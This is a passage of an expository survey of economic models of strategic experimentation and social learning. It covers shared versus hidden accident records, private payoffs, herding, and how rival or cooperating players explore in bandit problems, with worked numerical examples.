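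Learners can do better if they may respond to what others did earlier. According to Hörner and Skrzypacz, equilibria of this kind can be fully efficient whenever news is bad. In the example, at a belief of 0.27, two learners who both explore expect a cost of 0.973 each, compared with 1 for the safe option. If both stop for good as soon as either pauses, a learner who pauses briefly saves almost nothing and loses the whole gain. The threat to stop is credible because at 0.27 neither would want to carry on alone.

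It is not known from these results whether people behave this way, and the laboratory test by Hoelzemann and Klein used only breakthroughs.

### Refusing free information

In the symmetric equilibrium of the accident model, learners in the middle range would turn down some free information about the risky option. In most single-person decisions, by contrast, free information can't hurt because the decision-maker can ignore it.

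Suppose two learners share a belief of 0.34 and can have a free public test that is equally likely to move it to 0.30 or 0.38. Without the test, each expects a cost of 0.892. With it, each expects a cost of 0.967 at 0.30 or 0.828 at 0.38, which averages 0.898, so they are slightly better off without the test.

The reason is that the test changes what the partner does. A bad result cuts the partner's effort from 34% to 8%, and a good one raises it to 72%. The average effort rises, but the test reduces the partner's effort when beliefs are pessimistic, which is when that effort is worth more because a player gives up more by exploring alone. In the example, a full unit of the partner's effort is worth 0.40 at a belief of 0.30 and only 0.24 at 0.38.

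The problem affects only small pieces of information. A test that revealed the truth would cut the expected cost from 0.892 to 0.66, and both learners would want it. Exploration also remains worthwhile, because an accident moves the belief all the way to zero. Keller and Rady note that learners in the symmetric equilibrium of the breakthrough model never have a reason to refuse information.

### Free-riders who gain nothing

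Learners can also take turns in the accident model, with one exploring while the other waits. In the most unequal equilibrium of this kind for the running example, learner A explores alone as the belief rises from 0.263 to 0.301. If no accident has occurred by then, B takes over and explores alone until the belief reaches 0.40, after which both explore.

B does worse than A, even though B rests while exploration has its highest expected cost and explores when that cost is lower. At a belief of 0.28, A expects a cost of 0.957, while B expects exactly 1, the same as if nobody ever explored. A's exploration benefits B only if it leads B to switch to the risky option at a point where switching makes B better off. But B takes over at the belief where it is indifferent between exploring alone and staying with the safe option, so it gains nothing by switching. A does gain, because it can free-ride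 while B explores.

In the breakthrough model, the learner that explored alone at the most pessimistic beliefs did worse than its partner, because this solo turn came last and exploration ended with it if no success arrived. Here the solo turn comes first, so the learner that takes it can benefit from everything that follows.

When learners take turns, exploration starts at a belief of 0.263 rather than 0.284. The pair's average cost is lower with turn-taking than in the symmetric equilibrium when the belief is below about 0.33, but higher above that. Keller and Rady contrast this with the breakthrough model, in which taking turns always gives a better average result.

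### When one accident is not proof

Even a well-designed aircraft battery can fail occasionally, so Keller and Rady also studied the case in which a good option has accidents, but at a lower rate than a bad one. An accident then makes learners more pessimistic but doesn't prove that the option is bad.

Suppose a good option has accidents one-fifth as often as a bad one. Each accident then cuts the odds that the option is good to a fifth of what they were. A belief of 0.9 that the option is good falls to 0.64, and a belief of 0.5 falls to 0.17. With the other numbers as before, a good option now costs 0.4 per unit of time. A lone learner explores only if its belief is above a threshold between 0.45 and 0.50, so an accident at 0.5 ends the exploration. The learner continues after an accident only if a long period without accidents had already raised its belief to at least about 0.82.

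When an option's danger shows only through accidents, learners can make a new kind of mistake. A few accidents close together can make them permanently abandon a good option they have already started to use.

The mathematics is also harder because a learner's decision now depends on what everyone will do after an accident. The efficient cutoff therefore has no simple formula, but Keller and Rady proved that it exists, is unique, and is lower than the belief at which learners would start if they planned to quit after the first accident. They also proved that there is again a single symmetric Markov equilibrium. The encouragement effect still occurs in that equilibrium, so learners start at some beliefs where a lone learner would not, but a cooperating group would start at more. Equilibria with unequal roles are much harder to construct because the learners' roles after an accident affect what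 each is willing to do before it.

### Shared and isolated accident records

When a single accident proves that an option is dangerous and everyone hears of it, all learners stop after the first accident. Learners who can't see each other's results each stop only after having an accident themselves. The table compares ten learners in these two situations, starting from a belief of 1/2. At that belief, even self-interested learners who share results explore at full effort, so free-riding doesn't affect the comparison.

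| Ten learners, starting belief 1/2 | Isolated records | Shared records |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, if the option is bad | 10 | 1 |
| Total use of a bad option | 10 units | 1 unit |
| Average time until the last learner stops | 2.9 units | 0.1 units |
| Expected cost per learner | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The figures for accidents and use are averages or certain outcomes for a bad option. The expected cost also allows for the equal chance that the option is good. If it is good, sharing records makes no difference at this belief, because everyone uses the option and nobody has an accident. So the whole benefit of sharing comes from the nine accidents it prevents when the option is bad. The isolated learners together try the bad option ten times as much as the group that shares records, but each only repeats what another has already found out.

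When learners are more pessimistic, sharing records can increase the number of accidents. Isolated learners who believe the option is good with probability 0.30 never try it, so they have no accidents and learn nothing. Ten self-interested learners with the same belief and shared records do try it. With probability 0.7, the option is bad and one of them will have an accident. They accept that risk because they will eventually know whether the option is good, and their expected loss falls from 1 to 0.87. Judging shared records only by the number of accidents would miss this benefit.

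These results also assume that warnings reach everyone instantly. Suppose a hundred learners use a bad option that causes each of them an accident once every ten years on average. If the others take a year to hear of the first accident and stop, about nine more learners will have an accident in that year. A delay leads to more accidents in a larger group because more learners are exposed before the warning arrives.

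### Public accidents, hidden use

People often hear about accidents without knowing how many others are using the option or for how long. Newspapers may report a company's chemical leak, for example, while the process it uses stays confidential. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) studies learners who see every accident immediately but cannot see whether anyone else is using the risky option. One accident again proves that the option is dangerous.

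Hiding use removes the encouragement effect. A learner that explores for a while without an accident makes its partner more confident, but only if the partner knows that it was exploring. In the symmetric equilibrium of the running example, no learner ever starts at a belief below 1/3, the cutoff for a lone learner. At beliefs of 2/5 and above, everyone starts at once.

Between these beliefs, no fixed schedule is an equilibrium. A learner that expects its partner to start soon prefers to wait and see whether an accident happens, but one that expects its partner to start late prefers to start at once rather than waste time. Bonatti and Hörner showed that learners must therefore choose their starting times at random, and that with two learners there is no other equilibrium.

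Splitting effort between the two options, as learners do when use is visible, is not an equilibrium here. If a learner secretly explored a little more than planned and had no accident, it would become more confident than its partner. It would then want to explore even more, so it does better to use one option at a time and switch completely.

Suppose two learners begin at a belief of 0.36. By Bonatti and Hörner's formulas, each starts at once with probability 1/8, starts at a random moment during the next 0.81 units of time with probability 5/16, and waits until the end of that period with probability 9/16.

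The two learners then disagree, although they began with the same belief and have seen the same public record. After 0.81 units of time without an accident, a learner that started at once holds a belief of 0.60, while one that waited holds a belief of 0.40. This is because the early starter knows that someone was using the option throughout, whereas the one that waited has to consider that there may have been no accidents because nobody was using it.

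At a belief of 0.36, the expected cost per learner is 0.96 for a learner alone, 0.92 for two whose use is hidden, 0.86 for two whose use is visible and 0.85 for two who cooperate. When use is hidden, the cost is no lower with three or ten learners than with two. Bonatti and Hörner found that in this case each learner delays so much that larger groups learn more slowly at first, and their members are no better off.

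Making use visible has the opposite effect in the breakthrough model. If others see a learner explore without success, they become more pessimistic and explore less, which makes exploring less attractive. Bonatti and Hörner point out that if use were hidden, learners would explore at full effort until they reached the lone learner's cutoff, without the endless delay of the symmetric equilibrium described earlier. Whether a regulator should publish usage figures therefore depends on how an option reveals its quality. If it does so through accidents, records of both use and harm are valuable. One of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's system for identifying medical devices, which provides information about both.

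They suggest that their model may help explain why firms and regions adopt new technologies at such different times. They cite research by Skinner and Staiger, which found that US states varied widely in their adoption of hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers. This is weak evidence for the model, since states also differ in income, climate and many other ways.

Bonatti and Hörner also consider remedies. An intermediary that privately advises each learner when to start can reduce costs by making the starting times more similar. An outside subsidy can increase exploration but doesn't coordinate it. Without insurance, the learner who has an accident bears the loss alone, even though the accident warns everyone. Group insurance, in which the other learners partly compensate that learner, can restore the efficient outcome whether or not use is visible.

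### Harm that nobody can undo

The accident model assumes that learners can go back to the safe option after an accident. This assumption can fail because either the choice or the harm is irreversible.

Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Frick and Ishii in which many people can adopt a new technology but can't later give it up. The more people have adopted it, the sooner public news about its quality is likely to arrive. If the news can only be good, someone who is willing to adopt anyway gains nothing by waiting. Everyone who gets the chance therefore adopts until a certain date, after which adoption stops if no good news has come. If the news can be bad, waiting protects people from being stuck with a harmful technology, so for a time only some of those who get the chance adopt, and adoption follows an S-shaped curve.

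Irreversibility can also help if it applies to the safe option. In the models with reversible choices, free-riders wait on the safe option and join in later. They couldn't do this if choosing the safe option were final, and Hörner and Skrzypacz note that efficient exploration is then an equilibrium.

In the accident model, an accident that destroys one learner but leaves the others unharmed counts as a very large loss. If v is 20 instead of 2, a lone learner needs a belief of 0.90 to start, and ten cooperating learners need 0.63. The survivors can use what the accident revealed, so it still makes sense for a group to start earlier than a lone learner.

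If every accident harms everyone, however, a cooperating group should be more cautious than a learner on its own. Suppose that, in the running example, each accident harms every learner as much as it harms the one that caused it. When learners share results, one accident is still enough to reveal the danger to all of them, but sharing no longer reduces the harm per learner. The efficient cutoff rises with group size, from 1/3 for one learner to 1/2 for two and 0.63 for ten.

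Self-interested learners may not be. Suppose two learners with a belief of 0.40 must each commit to either using the risky option until the first accident or never using it. The table shows their expected costs.

| At a belief of 0.40 | The other explores | The other never explores |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a learner that explores | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Cost to a learner that never explores | 1.6 | 1.0 |

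Each learner does better by exploring, whatever the other does, because staying with the safe option gives no protection from the other's accidents. But both would be better off if neither explored, so they face a prisoner's dilemma and explore too much. They might avoid this if they could respond to each other over time. Hörner and Skrzypacz wrote in 2016 that they knew of no model in which strategic interaction leads to too much experimentation. But in most of the models they surveyed, learners affect each other only through information, so one learner's accidents can't harm another.

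If the first accident ends all payoffs for everyone, nobody can act on the information it provides. In the earlier example of a bad option that pays 2 until an event ends all payoffs, a lone learner with ρ = 1 started at any belief above zero. If the event would end everyone's payoffs, two cooperating learners should start only if their belief is at least 1/4, and ten only if it is at least 0.45. With more users, the event comes sooner and more people lose their payoffs. In the ordinary accident model, more users also make the first accident come sooner, but it serves as a warning that lets the whole group stop sooner.

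## Learning from what others do when their results are hidden

People can often see what others do without seeing how it turns out. *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2004) gives the example of fishermen who can count the boats still at sea but can't see anyone's catch. An observer has to infer the results from behaviour. Someone who keeps using a risky option has probably done well with it, and someone who gives it up probably hasn't.

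Hidden results slow the spread of information, but they can keep a group exploring for longer because its members don't see each other's failures. Hörner and Skrzypacz wrote in 2016 that the problem of learners who see each other's actions but not their results was still largely unsolved. Economists have since solved more of it, mostly for two learners and for options that reveal their quality through successes.

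### How much a choice reveals

Suppose that learner A's own results leave it with a belief of 0.4 that an option is good. Learner B started using the same option a month ago. A knows B's habits well enough to say that B would still be using the option with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad. By Bayes' rule,

A's new odds = A's odds from its own results × P(B still using it, if good) / P(B still using it, if bad).

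If B is still using the option, A's odds double from 2:3 to 4:3, and its belief rises to 0.57. If B has stopped, A's odds are multiplied by 0.2/0.6, so they fall to 2:9 and its belief falls to 0.18.

Continuing to use an option is weaker evidence that it is good when the person doing so rarely gives up. If B would still be using a good option with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.95, B's persistence raises A's belief that the option is good only from 0.40 to 0.41. But if B stops, A's belief falls to 0.12. A therefore has to know B's stopping rule to learn anything from B's choices.

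When learners can see each other's choices but not each other's results, learner B's rule for continuing with a risky option may depend on what learner A does. B may be continuing because its own results were good, or because it saw A continue and took that as a good sign. To tell these apart, A needs to form a belief about what B thinks A has seen, and so on without end.

### When leaving is final

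Rosenberg and colleagues (2007) made the problem manageable by assuming that anyone who leaves the risky option can never return. Each player sees its own payoffs and who has left. Payoffs vary from round to round, averaging above zero if the option is good and below zero if it is bad, so no player can tell which it is from a single payoff. Because leaving is final, nobody can free-ride.

In every equilibrium, a player leaves when the belief based on its own results alone falls below a cutoff. With two players, this cutoff is lower than a lone learner's and never rises while the other player remains. The other's presence is good news about the option, and a player who stays can also learn from what the other does next, so each explores for longer than it would alone. Once one leaves, the remaining player is in the position of a lone learner who has just received bad news, which can lead it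 to leave too.

Rosenberg and colleagues proved that two players can't keep each other in a bad option forever, each reassured by the other's presence. If B were going to stay whatever its results, A would eventually learn nothing from B's presence. A would then rely on its own results and sooner or later leave. If the option is good, there is some chance that everyone stays forever, but players may also leave it by mistake.

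In a large group, players can tell almost at once from the number of departures whether the risky option is good. Suppose its payoffs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 1 if the option is good and −1 if it is bad. The safe option pays 0, players start with a belief of 1/2 that the risky option is good, and a payoff one round later counts for 0.9 of a payoff now. After the first round, players expect the departures to reveal the option's quality, so they leave only if their own payoff has lowered their belief below 1/11. About 1.6% leave if the option is good and 44% if it is bad, so everyone who stayed can then tell which it is. If the option is good, the 1.6% who left bear the lasting loss from hidden results.

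Pauli Murto and Juuso Välimäki published a related model in 2011 in which players cannot return after they exit. Players in this model also stay longer because they can watch each other. Information comes out in waves of exits, because one exit discourages the remaining players and leads to more exits.

### Keeping results secret and then reporting them

If learners can return to the risky option, free-riding becomes possible again. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2012) studies two learners who choose in rounds, starting with the case where results are public. One success proves that the option is good. If a lone learner would give up after K unsuccessful trials, then in any Nash equilibrium (where no learner can gain by changing only its own plan), the pair gives up after K − 1, K or K + 1 unsuccessful trials in total.

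As in the breakthrough model, exploration ends about where a lone learner would stop. The total number of trials can exceed K because both learners may try the risky option in the final round. With N learners, the total is at most K + N − 1.

In a version of the running example played in rounds, the safe option pays 1, a good risky option succeeds in one trial in ten and pays 2 on average, and a bad one pays nothing. Payoffs lose a tenth of their value each round. Learners start out 3/4 sure that the risky option is good. A lone learner gives up after 17 failures. Two learners who see each other's results make 17 or 18 trials between them, but under the best plan in which both act alike, they make 20.

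Heidhues and colleagues then hid the results but let the learners talk. They cannot check each other's claims, yet they have no reason to lie. A learner that has had a success gains nothing by hiding it, because it will use the option forever whatever its partner believes. If a learner falsely claims a success, its partner believes it and uses the option forever, so the liar can no longer learn anything from what its partner does.

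If the learners report honestly after every round, they are in the same situation as when results are public. They do better by waiting to report. In the example, each makes ten trials without telling the other how they went. A learner that has failed ten times still has a belief of 0.51, because it knows only about its own failures. Trying the option is worthwhile for its immediate payoff at any belief above 1/2, so neither learner is tempted to stop early. After ten rounds, they tell each other whether they have had a success. If all 20 trials failed, their shared belief drops to 0.27 and both stop, as the best symmetric plan requires. With public results, they would have discouraged each other before completing the 20 trials.

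This arrangement works only if learners are optimistic enough, which in the example means a starting belief of at least about 0.74. For less optimistic learners, Heidhues and colleagues found another efficient equilibrium if rounds are short enough, but it requires learners who see their partner pause to conclude that the partner has already had a success. They concede that readers may find this unconvincing. According to a later version of *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, the reports need only two possible values, provided that successes are not too frequent.

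### Continuing in order to look successful

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, study learners who cannot talk to each other. The paper has the same title as the one by Heidhues and colleagues, and is an earlier version of the 2026 paper mentioned in connection with free-riding. Two learners take turns choosing an option. Each sees the other's choices but not the payoffs, and one success again proves that the option is good.

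When learners don't talk, one of them can gain by hiding a failure. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and the starting belief is 0.36, just above the lone learner's cutoff of 0.345. One failure lowers the belief to 0.336, so there is exactly one trial if results are public. If results are private and B expects A to stop after a failure, a second trial by A convinces B that A has had a success, and B starts using the option too. A runs one more trial but will learn the results of two. Under the condition Renault and colleagues calculated, this is worthwhile in the example at any belief above 0.276. A's belief after a failure is still higher than that, so A would continue, and a plan with only one trial can't be an equilibrium unless the learners randomise.

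B will recognize this and treat A's second trial as weaker evidence. As a result, for some starting beliefs, every plausible equilibrium involves learners choosing at random whether to continue.

The main theorem is that, in every Nash equilibrium, if the option is bad, the two learners together make at least as many trials as a lone learner would, and they always stop eventually. A learner that knows only that its partner has kept trying must allow that some of those trials may have succeeded, so it is at least as optimistic as it would be if it had seen them all fail.

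Renault and colleagues derived tighter limits on the total number of trials for equilibria in which learners don't randomise. In these equilibria, a learner that sees its partner return to the safe option infers that the partner's trials failed. The total is no more than two below the efficient number and no more than twice that number. It can be twice as large because each learner may run almost all of the efficient number of trials without knowing that the other has done the same.

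The table shows what these results imply for the example with a starting belief of 3/4. The last row gives the range the theory allows, though an equilibrium of this kind may not exist for some sets of payoffs.

| Starting belief 3/4 | Total trials, if all fail | Chance of missing a good option |
|---|---|---|
| One learner | 17 | 17% |
| Two, public results | 17 or 18 | 15–17% |
| Two, private results, reports after ten rounds | 20 | 12% |
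| Two, private results, no talk or randomising | 20 to 40 | 1–12% |

A pair can thus learn more about an option when results are private than when they are public, but partly by repeating each other's trials. In this model, an unnecessary trial costs only some forgone income. If trials can injure someone, running forty when twenty would be enough is much worse.

### Learners who start with different beliefs

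The theorem of Renault and colleagues concerns the group's total. Each member may still explore less than it would alone, as Narayanan (2022) found for groups of any size in *Social learning via actions in bandit environments*. Narayanan studied what he calls cascade equilibria, in which everyone starts on the risky option and each learner switches to the safe one on a set date if all its trials have failed. If a learner continues past its date, the others conclude that it has had a success and use the risky option forever.

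If all learners start with the same belief, none of them explores for longer than it would alone. On the last date when anyone explores, the others have already stopped or are about to. A learner still exploring then can no longer affect what it will find out from them, so it weighs its final trial as a lone learner would.

When learners start with different beliefs, one may explore longer than it would alone to keep more optimistic learners from stopping. In Narayanan's example, learner A is fairly pessimistic and would give up after three failures if alone. B and C are more optimistic and would each give up after five.

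Suppose all three have failed in every round so far. If A stops in round four, it reveals that its first three trials failed. By the end of that round, B and C have each failed four times, so with A's three failures, each knows of seven. Both then stop, and A learns the results of their eight trials. If A makes a fourth trial and stops in round five, B and C don't know about A's failures when they choose in that round, so each makes a fifth trial. A then learns the results of their ten trials.

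If a good option succeeds once in twenty trials on average, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% for the eight and 40% for the ten. A's fourth trial is only slightly unattractive in itself, so a patient A makes it, exploring for four rounds instead of the three it would explore alone.

The most optimistic learner has no such reason to continue. It is always among the last to stop, and it never explores for longer than it would alone. Among the others, a more pessimistic learner can explore for longer than a more optimistic one. Narayanan predicts that if learners could sign contracts before they start, the most optimistic one would buy the rights to everyone's payoffs and then explore as much as it thought efficient for the whole group. He suggests this as one reason established firms buy start-ups.

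Narayanan proved that cascade equilibria exist if learners start with the same or nearly the same beliefs and the immediate payoff from exploring is large enough compared with the value of waiting to see what others do. He left open how widely they exist outside these conditions. Other equilibria are possible. For example, learners could switch briefly to the safe option to tell each other about their failures, at the risk of becoming discouraged too soon.

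### Herding

In the models so far, learners combine others' behaviour with their own results. In herding, people follow the crowd regardless of their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee described this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In their models, people choose one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them.

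Suppose an option is equally likely to be good or dangerous, and each person has one piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time. A person adopts the option if it seems more likely to be good than dangerous, and follows their own evidence if the two seem equally likely. The first two people follow their own evidence. If both adopt, the third person can infer that both had favourable evidence. Even if the third person's own evidence is unfavourable, it cancels only one of those two pieces, so the option still seems 70% likely to be good. The third person therefore adopts whatever their own evidence shows, and so does everyone after them.

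From then on, later choices add no information. The thousandth person sees 999 adoptions but can learn no more from them than from the first two. The whole group ends up making the wrong choice about 16% of the time, having used the evidence of only three or four people on average. If a hundred people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

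Herding can start with the first person if the stakes are uneven. Suppose the harm from a dangerous option is four times as large as the benefit from a good one, so a person adopts the option only if they believe it is good with probability above 0.8. Favourable evidence raises the first person's belief only to 0.7, so they refuse whatever their evidence. The second person therefore learns nothing from the refusal and is in the same position, as is everyone after them. Nobody ever tries the option, even if it is good. Two pieces of favourable evidence together would raise the belief to 0.84, which is enough to adopt.

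If the harm is instead a quarter of the benefit, a person adopts at any belief above 0.2. Unfavourable evidence lowers the belief only to 0.3, so everyone adopts, even if the option is dangerous. Two pieces of unfavourable evidence would lower the belief to 0.16 and prevent adoption, but nobody learns of more than one.

These herds last because each person receives evidence only once and makes only one choice. In Rosenberg and colleagues' model, players keep getting new results while they use the risky option, so a group can't stay with it forever if it is bad. A group that wrongly avoids a good option, however, gets no new results that could correct the mistake.

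How soon a group drops a dangerous option depends on whether others can see harmed users stop using it. Suppose a dangerous option gives each user a 10% chance of an accident each year, users stop after an accident, and another 5% of users stop each year for unrelated reasons. If a user thinks the probability that the option is good is 0.84, learning that one neighbour stopped during the year lowers it to 0.65, which may not be enough to make them stop too. But someone who can watch a thousand users will see about 145 of them stop in the first year, rather than the 50 or so expected if the option were safe, and can be almost certain that something is wrong. If people use the option only once, or have to continue after an accident, others get no warning from their behaviour, and newcomers can keep adopting it long after many people have been harmed.

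## Rivals who can copy each other

The learners described so far care only about their own payoffs, so they lose nothing if someone else profits from their trials. But when two firms compete in a saturated market, one firm's gain is the other's loss, so a firm that tests a new option has to consider what its competitor will learn by watching.

Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, studied how rivalry and cooperation change exploration. Two players, Alice and Bob, each choose between a safe and a risky option in every round. A choice either succeeds and pays 1 or fails and pays 0. The safe option succeeds with a known probability s. The risky option has the same unknown success probability for both players, and their initial opinion about it is also the same, with mean m and variance w. Each player sees which option the other chooses but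 not whether it succeeds. As before, β is the discount factor per round, which can also stand for the chance that the game continues after each round.

Each player tries to maximise

own total reward + κ × the other player's total reward.

The number κ is the cooperation weight. Pure rivals have κ = −1 and care only about how far ahead of the other player they are. Self-interested players have κ = 0. Full partners have κ = 1 and count the other player's reward as their own. Brânzei and Peres suggest ants and bees as examples, because members of a colony are genetically almost identical.

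### What a trial is worth when someone copies it

Suppose the players consider every success probability of the risky option equally likely (a uniform prior), so m = 0.5 and w = 1/12. Let β = 0.9 and s = 0.6. Alice tries the risky option once. If it succeeds, she stays with it for good, and if it fails, she goes back to the safe option.

The trial lowers her expected payoff in that round by 0.1. It succeeds half the time, and a success raises her estimate to 2/3. She therefore expects 0.633 per round from the next round on, instead of 0.6. With discounting, this improvement is worth 0.3 today, so a lone learner would gain a net 0.2 from the plan.

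Now suppose that Bob stays with the safe option for two rounds and then copies whatever Alice did in the previous round. He can't see the result of her trial, but her next choice reveals it. He gets the same improvement one round later than she does, which is worth 0.27 to him, and he gives up nothing for the trial.

| Cooperation weight | Value of the trial to Alice |
|---|---|
| κ = −1, pure rivals | 0.20 − 0.27 = −0.07 |
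| κ = 0, self-interested | 0.20 |
| κ = 1, full partners | 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47 |

Both players end up with more successes than if Alice had never tried the option, but as a pure rival, she regrets the trial because Bob gains more from it than she does. In this example, the trial is worth making if κ is above about −0.74, so a player who cared a little about their own reward as well as their lead might make it.

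### Why pure rivals stop early

Alice might have a better plan than a single trial. To rule this out, Brânzei and Peres fixed Bob's copying rule and let Alice choose her best response to it. Bob stays with the safe option until Alice explores. He then stays with it for one more round, and after that he always repeats her previous choice.

Let T be Alice's expected total reward from her first trial onwards, discounted to the round of that trial. The trial itself brings m on average, so the rest is worth T − m. Bob gets s in the round of the trial and s again in the next round. From then on he expects what Alice expected one round earlier, because the risky option is equally good for both of them. These delayed rewards are worth β(T − m) to him. Alice's lead is therefore

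T − s − βs − β(T − m) = (1 − β)T + βm − (1 + β)s.

Bob only repeats Alice's choices, so she learns nothing from watching him and can't earn more than a single learner would. If s equals the Gittins index G, a single learner is indifferent between the two options, so the best plan that starts with a trial is worth the same as receiving G in every round, which is G/(1 − β). If s is lower, the plan can't be worth more, because the option that Alice falls back on pays less. So T is at most G/(1 − β), and

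Alice's lead ≤ G + βm − (1 + β)s.

The right-hand side is negative if

s > (mβ + G)/(1 + β).

Above this value, a player who explores first can expect to fall behind a rival who copies. The game is symmetric, so each player has a strategy that at least keeps them level on average. Such a strategy can't include exploring first, because it would lose to a rival who follows the copying rule, so neither player ever explores.

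The threshold is a weighted average of m and G. Since m is below G, the threshold is too, so there is always a range of safe payoffs at which a single learner would explore but two pure rivals would not. If s is above G, neither a single learner nor the rivals would explore.

The rivals stay with the safe option only because each is ready to copy the other. If Bob always used the safe option, whatever Alice did, she could explore as a lone learner would and win. An optimal strategy therefore has to include a response to the other rival trying the risky option, even though neither ends up trying it.

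### Numbers for the uniform prior

The Gittins index has no simple formula in this example, but a computer can find it quickly. Edwards (2019) describes one method in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*. It starts with a guess for the safe payoff, works backwards from a distant final round to check whether the risky option is worth starting, then adjusts the guess. A table in Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives G = 0.7029 for a uniform prior and β = 0.9.

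The threshold for pure rivals is then (0.45 + 0.7029)/1.9, or about 0.607. A single learner explores at any safe payoff below 0.703, while two rivals never explore when the safe payoff is above 0.607.

Suppose the safe option pays 0.65. By Weber's figures, a single learner should try the risky option. A failure lowers the index to 0.500, so the learner gives up on it. A success raises the index to 0.800, so the learner continues. Two rivals never try the risky option, so they never find out whether it is better than the safe one, which it is with probability 0.35.

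The true threshold is lower than 0.607, because the general argument overestimates what Alice can earn when s is below G. For the uniform prior, Brânzei and Peres instead used the fact that, after her first trial, Alice can't do better than someone who knows the risky option's true success probability. That person would average (1 + s²)/2 per round. With β = 0.9, their inequality shows that rivals never explore when s is above 0.58.

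### Why rivals explore at all

A myopic learner explores only if s is below m. Pure rivals explore at slightly higher safe payoffs, because copying takes time. Bob sees Alice's second choice only after he has made his own, so she can use the result of her trial for one round before he can.

Suppose the safe payoff is 0.54. In the first round, Alice tries the risky option and Bob doesn't, which puts her 0.04 behind on average. In the second round, she continues if the trial succeeded and returns to the safe option if it failed, so she expects 0.603, while Bob gets 0.54 if he stays with the safe option. Discounted to the first round, her advantage is worth 0.057, which is more than the 0.04 she lost. She then knows at least as much as Bob, so she can do at least as well as he does from the third round on.

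Bob could explore in the second round instead. He would then have a result that Alice can't see, but he would expect only 0.5 in that round. If her trial failed, Alice could limit her loss by waiting and then copying him. Brânzei and Peres calculate that she would still finish at least 0.04 ahead. Either player would therefore fall behind by letting the other explore alone in the first round, so both try the risky option in that round.

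With β = 0.9, the same reasoning works for any safe payoff below 0.55. Rivals facing a uniform prior therefore stop exploring once the safe payoff reaches a level somewhere between 0.55 and 0.58. Brânzei and Peres conjecture that in general a single threshold separates the safe payoffs at which rivals always explore from those at which they never do.

For other priors, they state that rivals explore when s is below m + βw/2, which would be 0.5375 in the example. This general bound is less certain because one line of the 2019 proof reverses the sign of s − m. The calculation for the uniform prior doesn't use that line and gives a higher figure.

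Once rivals have started exploring, they may also want to hide what they find. If Alice keeps choosing the risky option after a success, she shows Bob that it looks good. She might do better to return to the safe option for a while, giving up some reward to keep him uninformed. Brânzei and Peres compare this with games studied by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, in which players make similar sacrifices. Brânzei and Peres left open whether rivals sometimes have to choose at random to play optimally.

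### When rivals can see each other's rewards

If Bob can see whether Alice's trial succeeds, he learns the result when she does and can act on it in the next round, so her trial gives her no information advantage. Brânzei and Peres note that pure rivals should then choose the option with the higher expected payoff in each round. In the example, they explore only if the safe payoff is below 0.5.

Making results public therefore reduces exploration by pure rivals, although the effect is small here because they already explore so little. Renault and colleagues found that it also reduces exploration by self-interested players, but those players still value public information for their own use. Pure rivals gain nothing from information that both receive at once, because it helps them equally.

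### Why patience makes little difference

A single learner explores more when it is more patient. Between pure rivals, however, a longer future adds almost nothing to the value of a trial, because the rival who copies the result also benefits from it over that time.

The case without discounting shows this most clearly. Suppose Alice makes her first trial in the first of many rounds, and Bob copies her as before. He receives s twice and then the same expected rewards as Alice, one round late. When we subtract his total from hers, everything cancels except her first and last rewards and his two safe ones:

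Alice's lead = m + her expected reward in the last round − 2s.

On average, her last reward can't exceed M, the highest success probability the risky option could have, as long as M is above s. Rivals therefore never explore if s is above (m + M)/2, the midpoint between the average and the best possible value, however many rounds are left. But a single learner will explore at any safe payoff below M if enough rounds are left.

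For the uniform prior, M = 1 and the midpoint is 0.75. Suppose the safe option yields an average of 0.8 successes per round and the game lasts a million rounds. The risky option is better with probability 0.2, and a player who knew its success rate from the start would average 0.82 successes per round. That knowledge would bring each player 20,000 more successes on average. Trying the risky option once sacrifices only 0.3 of a success on average, but two pure rivals never try it.

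Discounting gives a similar contrast. As β rises from 0.9 towards 1, the single learner's threshold for the uniform prior rises from 0.703 towards 1. Brânzei and Peres showed that as β approaches 1, rivals explore below 5/9, or about 0.556, and stop above 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Both figures are almost the same as at β = 0.9.

### Partners

Full partners can agree on a plan before the game starts, but after that they can communicate only through their choices. Brânzei and Peres proved that full partners explore at some safe payoffs at which a single learner would not.

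The proof uses the copying rule again. Suppose the safe payoff equals G and Alice explores as a single learner would, while Bob copies her. By the definition of G, exploring does not change Alice's expected total. Bob gains at least β(G − m), which is 0.18 in the example, because he uses her information without making the first trial himself. The pair is therefore better off exploring at G, and also at safe payoffs slightly above it. With β = 0.9, they explore at safe payoffs up to at least 0.71.

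Partners explore only when the safe payoff is low enough. Even if a single trial turned the risky option into a certain success for both players from the next round on, the trial wouldn't be worthwhile at a safe payoff above 0.97. If, more realistically, the first trial revealed the true success probability to both players, they should not explore at a safe payoff above about 0.81.

The table collects the results for the uniform prior and β = 0.9. Where the two figures differ, the exact threshold lies between them.

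| Players | Explore at safe payoffs up to at least | Never explore above |
|---|---|---|
| Pure rivals who see each other's rewards | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pure rivals who see only choices | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| One learner | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Two self-interested players who see only choices | 0.70 | not established |
| Full partners who see only choices | 0.71 | 0.81 |

### Self-interested players

With κ = 0, the game resembles Renault and colleagues' game, except that a single success no longer proves that the risky option is good. If s is below G, at least one player is certain to explore eventually in every Nash equilibrium, because a player who expected never to learn from the other would do better to explore alone. The probability that both are still waiting falls exponentially with time.

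If s is above G, there is an equilibrium in which neither player ever explores, because neither expects the other to start. Self-interested players can therefore fail to explore in cases where partners would.

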